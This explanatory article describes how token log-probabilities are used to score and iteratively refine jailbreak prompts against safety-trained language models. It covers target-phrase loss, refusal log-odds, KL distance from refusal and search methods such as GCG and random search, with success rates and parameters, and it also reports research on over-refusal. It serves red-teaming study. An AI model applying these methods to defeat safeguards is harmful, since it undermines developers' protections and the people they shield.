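# Scoring and refining adversarial prompts with token log-probabilities

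## Background: token probabilities, refusals and jailbreak prompts

Scoring prompts with token log-probabilities is a way of testing the safeguards of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests. To test how firm a refusal is, a tester can reword the request and see whether the model answers. Usually it refuses again in much the same way. But the model generates its replies from numerical probabilities, and a tester who can read them may be able to tell that one wording brought the model closer to answering than another. The tester can then keep the better wording and refine it, and a program can repeat the process many times.

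### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first produces a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four. This gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, which add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of them with a probability close to zero at any given point.

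To write a reply, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always yields the same reply. More commonly, the software samples, which means it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. It would then pick "that" about eight times in a hundred. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. Because of sampling, a model that nearly always refuses a request may occasionally begin its reply with a different word and continue from there.

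The same numbers give the probability of a whole phrase. By the chain rule of probability, one multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second token given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, until the phrase ends. The trouble is that every factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks quickly, and with enough tokens it becomes too small for a computer to store. For this reason, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, explain, practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. For a prompt *x* and a phrase of *n* tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ:

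log P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

Here "log" means the natural logarithm. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and the model gives the three tokens of "Here you go" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The phrase then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02. Raising *e* to that power gives 0.36 again.

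A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the phrase. An increase of 0.69 doubles the probability, and an increase of 2.3 multiplies it by ten. The scale is most useful for unlikely phrases. If a phrase's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log-probability rises from −13.8 to −6.9. That change is easy to measure, but someone who read a handful of replies before and after would most likely never see the phrase. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the formula to refusals. They measured how likely a model was to open its reply with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here is", which is one of several things that could be scored.

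### How models learn to refuse

Developers train a chatbot's model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of instructions and the right responses. In the last stage, preference alignment, the training data pair each prompt with two replies, one accepted and one rejected, and training pushes the model toward the accepted one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about how to embezzle money. The accepted reply points out that embezzlement is a felony and declines, while the rejected one starts to help.

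Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests the developer does not want it to fulfil. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model learns to associate cues in the wording with refusal. Some of those cues are harmless, so the model also refuses innocent requests that contain them, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks this effect during the fine-tuning of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts, where it should have stayed near zero. Inside the model, refusal is therefore a matter of degree, even if the reply sounds categorical.

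Refusals also tend to sound alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a typical safety response into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale for it. It also notes that safety datasets contain standardized refusal templates. A model trained on many near-identical openings will reproduce them.

How well refusal training holds up depends partly on the method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three open models: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a form of preference optimization. They wanted refusal that didn't depend on a few fragile components of the network, left the model's general ability intact, and could be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three, and they caution against treating current methods as a reliable defence.

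*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models in ChatGPT were traditionally trained either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it outright. That worked for openly malicious prompts but was brittle when a user obscured the purpose of a request. It also suited biology and cybersecurity badly, because a general answer in those fields can be safe when a detailed one is not. OpenAI has since moved to training models on whether their *output* is safe. In the GPT-5 system card, it reports that GPT-5 models trained this way were safer and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model with refusal training. A reply that helps with part of a request is neither a refusal nor full compliance, which complicates any score based only on the opening words.

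### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak prompt gets a model to produce what its training should have made it refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put this formally. Given a target model LLM, a harmful goal *G* and a judge that compares replies with goals, the task is to find a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = True

*P* can be a token sequence of any length. It does not have to read like ordinary language, and the prompts that automated searches find often do not. Under this definition, success also depends on the judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or a second language model.

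Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, although the two terms are often confused. If a developer has trained a model not to reveal the endings of detective novels, a reader who rewords the question until the model names the murderer has jailbroken it. Prompt injection occurs if another reader asks the same model to summarize a web page of book reviews, and the model follows a hidden line on the page telling it to recommend a particular shop. The model has broken no rule about content, but it has followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give it.

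The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction. NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker writes to the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead alters a web page, document or other outside source that the model will read. Jailbreaks and injections can overlap, since an attacker may inject a jailbreak. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) identifies the weakness behind injection, which is that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Log-probability scoring belongs to the work on jailbreaks.

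Developers look for jailbreaks in their own models so they can fix the weaknesses before release, a practice known as red teaming. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that manual red teaming could not cover the range of situations a model would meet, so developers needed automated methods. They compared 18 such methods on 33 models and defences and found that no attack worked against all of them and no defence stopped every attack. Training a model against one of the automated attacks made it considerably harder to jailbreak.

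Testers outside the companies test models to check a developer's assurances, compare defences on equal terms, and warn the developer of what they find. Zou and colleagues, most of whom worked at universities or non-profit groups, shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Chao and colleagues keep a public archive of successful prompts, partly so that developers can train new models to resist them. Attackers can read such an archive too, so the field has been hesitant to release prompts.

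### What the tester can see

How much a tester can measure depends on how the developer has released the model. With an open release, the tester has the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and can run the model on their own machine. They can then see the entire next-token distribution and the gradients, which indicate how a change in the prompt would alter the score. If the developer hosts the model and offers access through a programming interface, the interface may return log-probabilities with the reply, usually only for the few most likely tokens, but many users get only text.

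The JailbreakBench leaderboard labels attacks as "white-box", "logprob" or "black-box". But *Steering Away from Refusal* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as black-box even when its interface returns some log-probabilities. A "black-box" result may therefore rest on log-probabilities that an ordinary chat user never sees.

### Attack success rate and the request sets

Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an automated judge or a person decides that the attack worked. If an attack works on 20 of 50 requests, its rate is 40%. The rate depends on several choices that are not visible in the percentage alone.

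The reported success rate depends partly on the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as a success if any of several replies passes the judge. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *p* = 0.01, where one attempt succeeds 1% of the time but 90 attempts yield at least one success about 60% of the time, with no improvement in the attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the replies also matters. When the judge only searched for set phrases, the number of tokens the model generated could shift the rate by up to 30%.

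An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the replies are judged. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, a check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that rated how specific and convincing the replies were gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final replies from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

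The requests come mostly from a few public sets of varying quality. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the oldest of the sets below, ask for bomb-making instructions. They built their own set partly in response.

| Set | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (Zou and colleagues) | 520 prompts | Testing whether an attack works across many harmful requests |
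| HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) | 510 behaviours: 400 text, 110 with images | Comparing attacks and defences under the same settings |
| JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues) | 100 harmful behaviours and 100 benign ones on the same topics | Reproducible tests, with a check for over-refusal |
| StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues) | 313 prompts in six categories | Measuring whether a reply gives useful, specific information |

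The sets overlap. About 18% of the harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench and 10% of the prompts in StrongREJECT come from AdvBench, so training a model against AdvBench also exposes it to part of the other two sets.

### When every reply is a refusal

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse a request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without any jailbreak. In their main benchmark, none of the three judges counted any of the requests as a success. When they sampled 100 replies to each request at an ordinary temperature setting, the judge that rated the content of the replies counted half of the requests as successes. The study did not establish how accurate that judge was, and some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the model had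 some chance of complying with requests it had appeared to refuse.

Some automated methods use a second language model to read each of the target's replies and propose a better prompt. Fu and colleagues observe that these methods stall when the target keeps returning the same refusal, because it is impossible to tell from only the text which prompts are better.

A tester tries two rewordings of a request on the model that will not reveal the endings of detective novels, and it refuses both. The probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" might have been one in a million for the first prompt and one in fifty for the second. Greedy decoding produces a refusal in both cases, and even ten sampled replies to each prompt would most likely contain no "Sure", but the log-probabilities differ, at −13.8 and −3.9.

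## What is scored: a phrase, a first token, or distance from refusal

The two rewordings of the question about a detective novel differed in the probability of one word, "Sure". Researchers have also scored several other quantities, some measuring how close the model is to a particular compliant opening and others measuring how far it has moved from its usual refusal. These measures can rank the same two prompts in opposite orders, so a reader needs to know which one a study used.

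### The loss on a target phrase

Zou and colleagues scored a whole phrase. They fixed a compliant opening in advance, the target phrase, and computed its target loss, which is the negative of its log-probability given the prompt. For a prompt *x* and a target phrase of *n* tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ:

L(*x*) = −log P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to open with the phrase, and it rises as the phrase becomes less likely. By the chain rule, it is a sum with one term per token. Each term is calculated with the earlier tokens of the phrase already in place, whether or not the model would have written them. Suppose a model trained to refuse pancake recipes gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 but, once "Sure" is there, gives the comma, "here" and "is" 0.95 each. "Sure" contributes 6.91 of the total loss of 7.06, and the other three tokens together contribute only 0.15.

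Zou and colleagues considered scoring a full answer but saw two problems. A request usually has many acceptable answers, and the one the tester writes down may be unlikely for this model. A full answer would also fit only one request, while they wanted a suffix that worked on many. Scoring only the first word has a different problem, because a prompt can make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject. If the user adds "Nevermind, tell me a joke", the model may well begin with "Sure" and then tell a joke. They therefore used a target phrase that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", and expected that a model which began this way would go on to answer the request.

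The probability of an opening is the total probability of every reply that starts with it. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the ideal score, which is the total probability of every reply that fulfils the request. Nobody can compute the ideal score because there are too many such replies, so testers use the probability that a reply opens with a target phrase instead. This wrongly includes replies that begin "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" and then stop or turn into a refusal, and it leaves out good recipes that begin any other way.

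Scoring several openings at once reduces the second error. Zhu and colleagues add up the probabilities of *k* openings and take the logarithm of the total:

L(*x*) = −log [P(opening 1 | *x*) + … + P(opening *k* | *x*)]

Adding the probabilities and then taking the logarithm gives a different score from adding the logarithms. Suppose the model gives "Sure, here is" a probability of 0.001 and "Here is" a probability of 0.10. The logarithm of the total is −2.29, almost the same as for "Here is" alone, so the unlikely opening barely changes the score. Adding the two logarithms instead gives −9.21, and most of that comes from "Sure, here is". A search using this score would then focus on making "Sure, here is" more likely, which is unnecessary because a reply can begin in only one way.

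Papers also differ in whether they sum the loss over the tokens or average it. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) averages it. For a single fixed phrase, both methods rank prompts the same way, because averaging divides every loss by the same number, but the choice matters when phrases differ in length. The three tokens of "Here you go" in the earlier example had a summed log-probability of −1.02, or −0.34 per token. A seven-token opening whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a sum of −1.56 but an average of −0.22, so it has the better average even though it is less likely to appear. Averaging can also hide an improbable first word. The pancake loss of 7.06 averages 1.77 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about one in six for each token, although the first token's probability is one in a thousand.

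### How the choice of phrase changes the loss

Models word their agreement to help differently, so a target phrase that is likely from one model may be unlikely from another. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*. They computed the average loss for different openings on the 520 AdvBench requests, with nothing added to the requests. The standard opening was "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The alternative was "I am happy to help you with that! Here is", chosen after looking at how Llama 2 and Llama 3 answer harmless questions. They also tried the alternative with a single space in front, because Llama 2 often begins its replies with one.

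| Model | "Sure, here is" | "I am happy to help you with that! Here is" | The same, with a leading space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.89 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.19 | 2.28 | 3.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.22 | 2.23 | 1.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.13 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

On Llama 3, the change of phrase cut the average loss from 3.13 to 1.26. The requests and the model were the same, so the model was no closer to answering them. The same change raised the loss on Vicuna and Guanaco. The leading space lowered the loss on Llama 2 from 2.23 to 1.37, raised it on Mistral from 2.28 to 3.04, and made no difference on Llama 3.

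The table also shows why the loss is a poor way to compare models. Llama 3 looks considerably harder to jailbreak than Llama 2 when the target is "Sure, here is", but much easier when the target is the longer opening without the space. These comparisons give little evidence about which model refuses more firmly, because the loss depends on both how likely a model is to help and which opening phrases it tends to use. The losses also can't be converted back into probabilities, because the paper doesn't specify whether they are sums or averages over tokens.

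Zhu and colleagues also found this mismatch, observing that Llama 3 rarely starts with "Sure" and often starts with "Here". When they shortened "Sure, here" to "Here" in the target phrases and reran Zou and colleagues' search on Llama 3, it consistently reached a lower loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues instead reported "I am happy to help you with that!" as a frequent opening for the same model. Both reports could be right under different settings, and "Sure" is not the usual opening in either. Zhu and colleagues then chose openings separately for each model, based partly on a low starting loss and partly on how often a full answer followed.

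### The first token alone

The simplest score uses one token. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, took the log-probability of a chosen word, usually "Sure", at the first position of the reply:

*s*(*x*) = log P("Sure" | *x*)

Higher is better for the attacker. They also tried "exactly" and "certainly" and saw no improvement.

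This appears to run into the problem of the joke, but Andriushchenko and colleagues placed each request inside a template, a fixed text that told the model which opening to use. "Sure" was the first word of a longer phrase specified in the prompt, so the template helped tie the word to the request, as the rest of the target phrase does for Zou and colleagues. Without such a template, a rise in the probability of "Sure" is weaker evidence, because nothing ties the word to the request.

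A first-token score can also measure refusal. *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, defines a refusal score from a set *R* of tokens that typically begin refusals, such as "Sorry" and "I":

*T*(*x*) = log (total probability of tokens in *R*) − log (total probability of all other tokens)

This is the log-odds of a refusal token. It is zero when the tokens in *R* hold half the probability, positive when they hold more, and negative when they hold less. A tester looking for weak points wants it to fall. Unlike the score for "Sure", it uses the whole distribution, and the tester does not have to guess how a compliant reply would begin.

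The name "refusal score" also has a second meaning. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives a reply a refusal score of 1 if it contains any of twelve set phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. That score requires a written reply and has only two values. The log-odds version is calculated from the probabilities before the model writes anything, and it can show a small shift even when the reply is still a refusal.

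The weak point of the log-odds version is its list of refusal tokens. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, includes a small test of the idea. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, a model's probability of starting its response with "I" was 0.95. For harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. On those figures, "I" is a strong sign of refusal, but it is also the first word of "I am happy to help you with that!", the opening that Sun, Liu and colleagues saw in Llama 3. For such a model, a score that lists "I" as a refusal token would count a polite agreement as a refusal, and it might not change at all if a prompt moved the model from "I cannot" to "I am happy".

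### The commonest refusal phrase

Scoring a few more tokens separates "I cannot" from "I am happy". In *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026) computed the log-probability of each model's most common refusal phrase, which they found by running the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench on each model. The phrase was "I can't" for Llama 3.3 70B and "I'm sorry" for Phi-4.

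A refusal phrase is scored the same way as a target phrase, except that the tester wants its log-probability to go down. A low value means that the model is unlikely to refuse in its most common wording, but it may still refuse in another. Suppose a model that won't give out pancake recipes opens with "I can't" 60% of the time, "I'm sorry" 30% of the time, and "Sure" 0.1% of the time. After the tester rewords the prompt, the figures are 5%, 85% and 0.1%. The log-probability of "I can't" has dropped from −0.51 to −3.00, a large improvement by this measure, even though the model has only switched from one refusal to another.

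Sun, Lam and colleagues did not use the refusal phrase on its own. They also chose a common acceptance phrase for each model, such as "Sure", and subtracted its log-probability:

*D*(*x*) = log P(refusal phrase | *x*) − log P(acceptance phrase | *x*)

A value of zero means that the two phrases are equally likely, and a positive value means that the refusal is more likely. The subtraction helps tie the score to a move toward agreement, but *D* can still fall when agreement has not become more likely. In the pancake example it falls from 6.40 to 3.91, even though "Sure" is no more likely than before. The temperature setting can also affect the size of the gap. Sun, Lam and colleagues set it to 0.1, and if the software applies the temperature before it computes the log-probabilities, the difference between two single tokens becomes ten times as large. Values taken at different temperatures are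 therefore not comparable.

The absolute level of a refusal phrase's log-probability can be misleading too. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the log-probability of "I can't" to measure how inclined Llama 3.2 3B was to refuse. They trained a simple statistical model to predict that number from features inside the network, then looked for the cut-off that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. On a set of 5,326 harmful prompts, the cut-off was −27.95, a probability below one in a trillion. Yet the model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts. Habibi and colleagues point out that the phrase's log-probability was low even for prompts the model refused.

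A phrase score measures how likely the model is to produce one exact sequence of tokens, so it leaves out refusals that start with a line break, use a curly apostrophe where the phrase has a straight one, or begin with a different word. It is therefore not the probability that the model will refuse, though it can still be useful for comparing two prompts on the same model.

### Distance from the refusal distribution

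Fu and colleagues avoided choosing a phrase at all. Their score compares the model's entire first-token distribution with the one it typically shows when it refuses. To build this reference, they send the model *N* harmful requests, record the distribution over the first token of each reply, and average them:

*P*_ref = (1/*N*) × (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_N)

This is the refusal distribution. For a new prompt with first-token distribution *P*, the score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

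KL(*P* ‖ *P*_ref) = Σ *P*(*t*) × log [*P*(*t*) / *P*_ref(*t*)]

The sum runs over all tokens *t*, and each token contributes its current probability multiplied by the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become. A token that has gone from 0.01 to 0.50 contributes 0.50 × log 50, or about 1.96. Tokens that have become less likely contribute negative amounts, but the total is never negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no fixed upper limit. The measure is not symmetrical, and in this direction it responds most strongly to tokens that are rare in refusals and have now become common.

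The method depends on refusals resembling one another. If every refusal began differently, the average would describe none of them, and a large distance from it would mean little. Fu and colleagues therefore measured how similar the first-token distributions were within a set of prompts. They first calculated the average distribution *M* of the set, then the KL divergence of each prompt's distribution from *M*, and took the mean of these divergences. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) of the set. With *N* distributions it cannot exceed log *N*, so they divided by log *N* to get a value between 0 and 1, and converted it into a similarity:

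*S* = 1 / (1 + JSD / log *N*)

If all the distributions in the set are the same, the divergence is 0 and *S* is 1. If there are two replies, one certain to begin with "Here" and the other with "Flour", their average gives each word a probability of 0.5. Each reply diverges from that average by log 2, so the normalised divergence is log 2 / log 2 = 1. *S* is then 0.5, its lowest possible value, so a similarity of 0.52 means almost no agreement.

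Fu and colleagues compared replies to harmful prompts, which they treated as refusals, with replies to benign prompts, which they treated as compliant. The last two columns below show the normalised divergence, obtained by reversing the final step of the formula, where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible.

| Model | Similarity, refusals | Similarity, compliant replies | Divergence, refusals | Divergence, compliant replies |
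|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.975 | 0.566 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.914 | 0.538 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.741 | 0.521 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

On all three models, the refusals were much more alike than the compliant replies. Fu and colleagues say this is because models learn stock refusals in safety training, while helpful answers begin in many different ways. The small test in *SDialog* is consistent with this.

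The refusal distribution fits some models much better than others. On Llama 3 the refusals are almost interchangeable, so the average describes each one well. On Qwen3 the divergence is more than ten times as large, and an ordinary refusal may be some distance from the average. Part of that spread could come from how Fu and colleagues built the sets. They sorted the prompts by what each one asked for and did not check how the model had replied. If Qwen3 answered some of the harmful requests, its compliant openings would be in the "refusal" set and in any reference built from those requests.

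When they put the requests inside jailbreak templates, using 100 from a public collection, the first-token distributions of the compliant replies became about as similar to one another as those of the refusals. A template tends to determine the form of the reply, so the model opens in much the same way whatever the question. Uniform openings are therefore a sign of refusal only when the prompts have no such template.

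The score measures distance from refusal, so a high score doesn't show that the model complied. A model that declines in French, starting with "Désolé", would score high because its output is far from an English refusal distribution. So would one that opened with a line break or changed the subject. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a high divergence can come from an irrelevant reply, and they test the highest-scoring templates on real requests before relying on them.

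### When the scores disagree

The earlier model that will not reveal the endings of detective novels can illustrate the scores if we group its possible first tokens into "Sorry", "Sure", "The" and everything else. Its refusal distribution gives these groups probabilities of 0.90, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04. A tester tries two rewordings of the question "Who did it?". Prompt A gives 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and prompt B gives 0.30, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05. If "Sorry" is the only refusal token, the scores are as follows.

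| Score | Refusal distribution | Prompt A | Prompt B | Better for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Sure" (higher is better) | −3.91 | −1.61 | −3.00 | A |
| Log-probability of "Sorry" (lower is better) | −0.11 | −0.36 | −1.20 | B |
| "Sorry" minus "Sure" (lower is better) | 3.81 | 1.25 | 1.79 | A |
| Log-odds of a refusal token (lower is better) | 2.20 | 0.85 | −0.85 | B |
| KL divergence from refusal (higher is better) | 0 | 0.31 | 1.35 | B |

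Both prompts improve on the refusal distribution by every measure, but which one ranks first depends on the measure. A ranks first when the score includes the probability of "Sure", because it makes that word ten times as likely. If the score only measures movement away from refusal, B is better, since it cuts the probability of "Sorry" by two-thirds.

Ranking by "Sure" doesn't account for how likely a refusal still is under prompt A. "Sorry" has a probability of 0.70, so greedy decoding would produce a refusal, and ordinary sampling would produce "Sure" about one time in five. The ranking also leaves out the 0.60 probability that has moved to "The" under prompt B, although the tester wanted a reply that begins "The murderer is the gardener".

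The ranking by KL divergence doesn't account for what follows "The". That token contributes 0.60 × log 15 = 1.62 to B's score, and the other three together bring the total down to 1.35. The score would be the same if the model continued with "The ending is something I can't reveal", which is only a refusal in different words. Distinguishing such a refusal from an answer requires looking at the tokens after "The", which none of the five scores in the table uses.

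## How the score steers the search for a better prompt

A program can use the score to rank thousands of prompts much faster than anyone can read the replies. Most programs that attack a model through its log-probabilities repeatedly make a small change to the prompt, score the changed prompt, and keep or discard the change. From time to time they let the model write a full reply, and they stop if a judge accepts that reply as an answer.

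### The loop on a harmless request

To get an answer from the model that will not reveal the endings of detective novels, a program adds a suffix of filler text to the question "Who did it?" and tries to raise the log-probability that the reply begins with "Sure".

| Step | Log-probability of "Sure" | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting suffix | −7.0 | 0.09% | |
| Replace one token | −4.1 | 1.7% | Keep |
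| Replace a second token | −4.9 | 0.7% | Discard |
| Replace a different token instead | −1.2 | 30% | Keep |

Each change the program kept raised the log-probability by 2.9, which multiplies the probability by about 18. The discarded change made "Sure" less likely, so the program restored the previous suffix and tried another change. Greedy decoding could still give a refusal at every step.

At a score of −1.2, about three sampled replies in ten will begin with "Sure", so real replies are worth reading. The search ends if one of them continues "the murderer is the gardener". If it continues "I know who did it, but I can't spoil the ending", the search goes on, because the score has improved but the tester still has no answer.

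A search that keeps only improvements may discard a change that would have worked well in combination with another. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, a suffix that no single replacement improves even though much better suffixes exist. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token replacements, and there are roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of that length, too many to try them all. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the few replacements they score and how they escape local optima.

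### Gradients as a shortlist

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method introduced by Zou and colleagues, uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. For each position in the suffix, the gradient estimates how the target loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed there. This estimate treats the loss as linear, which is reasonable for tiny adjustments but crude for swapping one token for another. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist, then computes the exact loss for a random sample of the shortlisted replacements.

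In the paper's experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and the shortlist had 256 replacements for each position, or 5,120 in all. At each step the program scored 512 of these and moved to the best one, even if it was worse than the current suffix. The loss could therefore rise for a step, which may help the search leave a dead end. A full run of 500 steps required 256,000 exact scores.

An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position first and considers replacements only there. Zou and colleagues compared it with GCG on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, scoring the same number of candidates per step. GCG succeeded on 99% of requests against Vicuna 7B and 56% against Llama 2 7B, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% and 45%. The gap was much wider when the model had to produce a given harmful string word for word. Of 100 strings, GCG succeeded on 88% with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, while AutoPrompt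 succeeded on 25% and 3%.

A single GCG suffix optimized on 25 requests together worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2, although suffixes tailored to one request at a time had worked on only 56%. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *PAL* that meeting several goals at once should not be easier than meeting one. They traced much of the low figure to the target phrase, which lacked Llama 2's usual leading space. Adding the space raised GCG's success rate on 50 AdvBench requests from 56% to 76%, and their other improvements brought it to 94% after 1,000 steps. These rates count replies that contain the target phrase verbatim, so they measure how often the search reached its target, not how useful the replies were.

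### Random changes

Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search instead of gradients. Their program replaced a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix and kept the change only if "Sure" became more likely. It ran for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts. Random search needs only the score, so it can work through an interface that returns log-probabilities, and it uses less memory than computing gradients. On Llama 3 8B, 4,000 iterations took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor.

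Andriushchenko and colleagues found that longer suffixes scored worse on average, even though they gave the search more tokens to adjust. Very long suffixes also tended to make the model answer an unrelated request, even when the search had succeeded in producing "Sure".

When Sitawarin and colleagues removed gradients from their improved version of GCG and drew replacements at random, the success rate after 1,000 steps on Llama 2 7B fell from 94% to 78%. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) found something similar on Vicuna 7B in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. Their program tried one replacement at every position, then spent the rest of the step on the position where the loss fell most. With gradients, this variant needed about half as many scores as the original GCG, and it still outperformed the original by about 30% without them.

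A more recent paper, *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026), compared GCG on an equal budget with RAILS, a local search that uses neither gradients nor a template. At each step, RAILS makes 1,024 random replacements and continues from the best. With a 20-token suffix and 250,000 scores on Llama 2 7B, the basic version of RAILS succeeded 42% of the time (±4 points) and GCG 45% (±5 points).

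*Claudini*, a 2026 study in which AI agents designed new search algorithms, reports very different results on a benchmark where each method tries to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Averaged over five models, GCG reached a loss of 4.43, compared with 12.33 for Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search and 13.01 for RAILS. The benchmark removed the template, the first-token score and the judge from Andriushchenko and colleagues' method, so it did not test the complete attack. A likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot often writes "Sure, here is" anyway, and many different changes to the prompt will make it more likely. A chatbot is unlikely to write ten random tokens, so few replacements help and random guessing seldom finds them.

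Nurlanov and colleagues also changed the loss. The ordinary target loss gives credit for making the later tokens of the phrase more likely even while the model would still open with "Sorry". Their version scores token *k* of the target phrase as follows:

- 100, if the model's own greedy output has already departed from the phrase before token *k*
- −log P(*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁), otherwise

Suppose the target is the four tokens of "Sure, here is" and the model's most likely first word is "Sorry". "Sure" gets its normal score, and the other three tokens get 100 each, whatever their probabilities. The search therefore gains little from improving those three until "Sure" is the most likely first word. RAILS gives this loss a weight of 0.9 and the ordinary loss a weight of 0.1. The idea is sensible, but removing this loss only lowered the full method's success rate on Llama 2 from 80% to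 77%.

### Proposals from another model

If the target model runs on a company's servers, every score costs money. GCG uses gradients only to make its shortlist, so Hayase and colleagues replaced them with a proxy model, Mistral 7B, which they ran on their own hardware. Their program kept a buffer of the 128 best prompts found so far. At each step it took the best one, made 8,192 random variants, scored them on the proxy, and sent only the 32 most promising to the target model. A variant that scored better than the worst prompt in the buffer replaced it.

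This is a best-first search. If the latest variants score worse than an earlier prompt, the program can return to that prompt, which a search that keeps only one suffix cannot do. The buffer also reduced the cost by about 30%. The target loss is a sum of terms that are never negative, so the program can stop adding them up once the total exceeds the loss of the worst prompt in the buffer.

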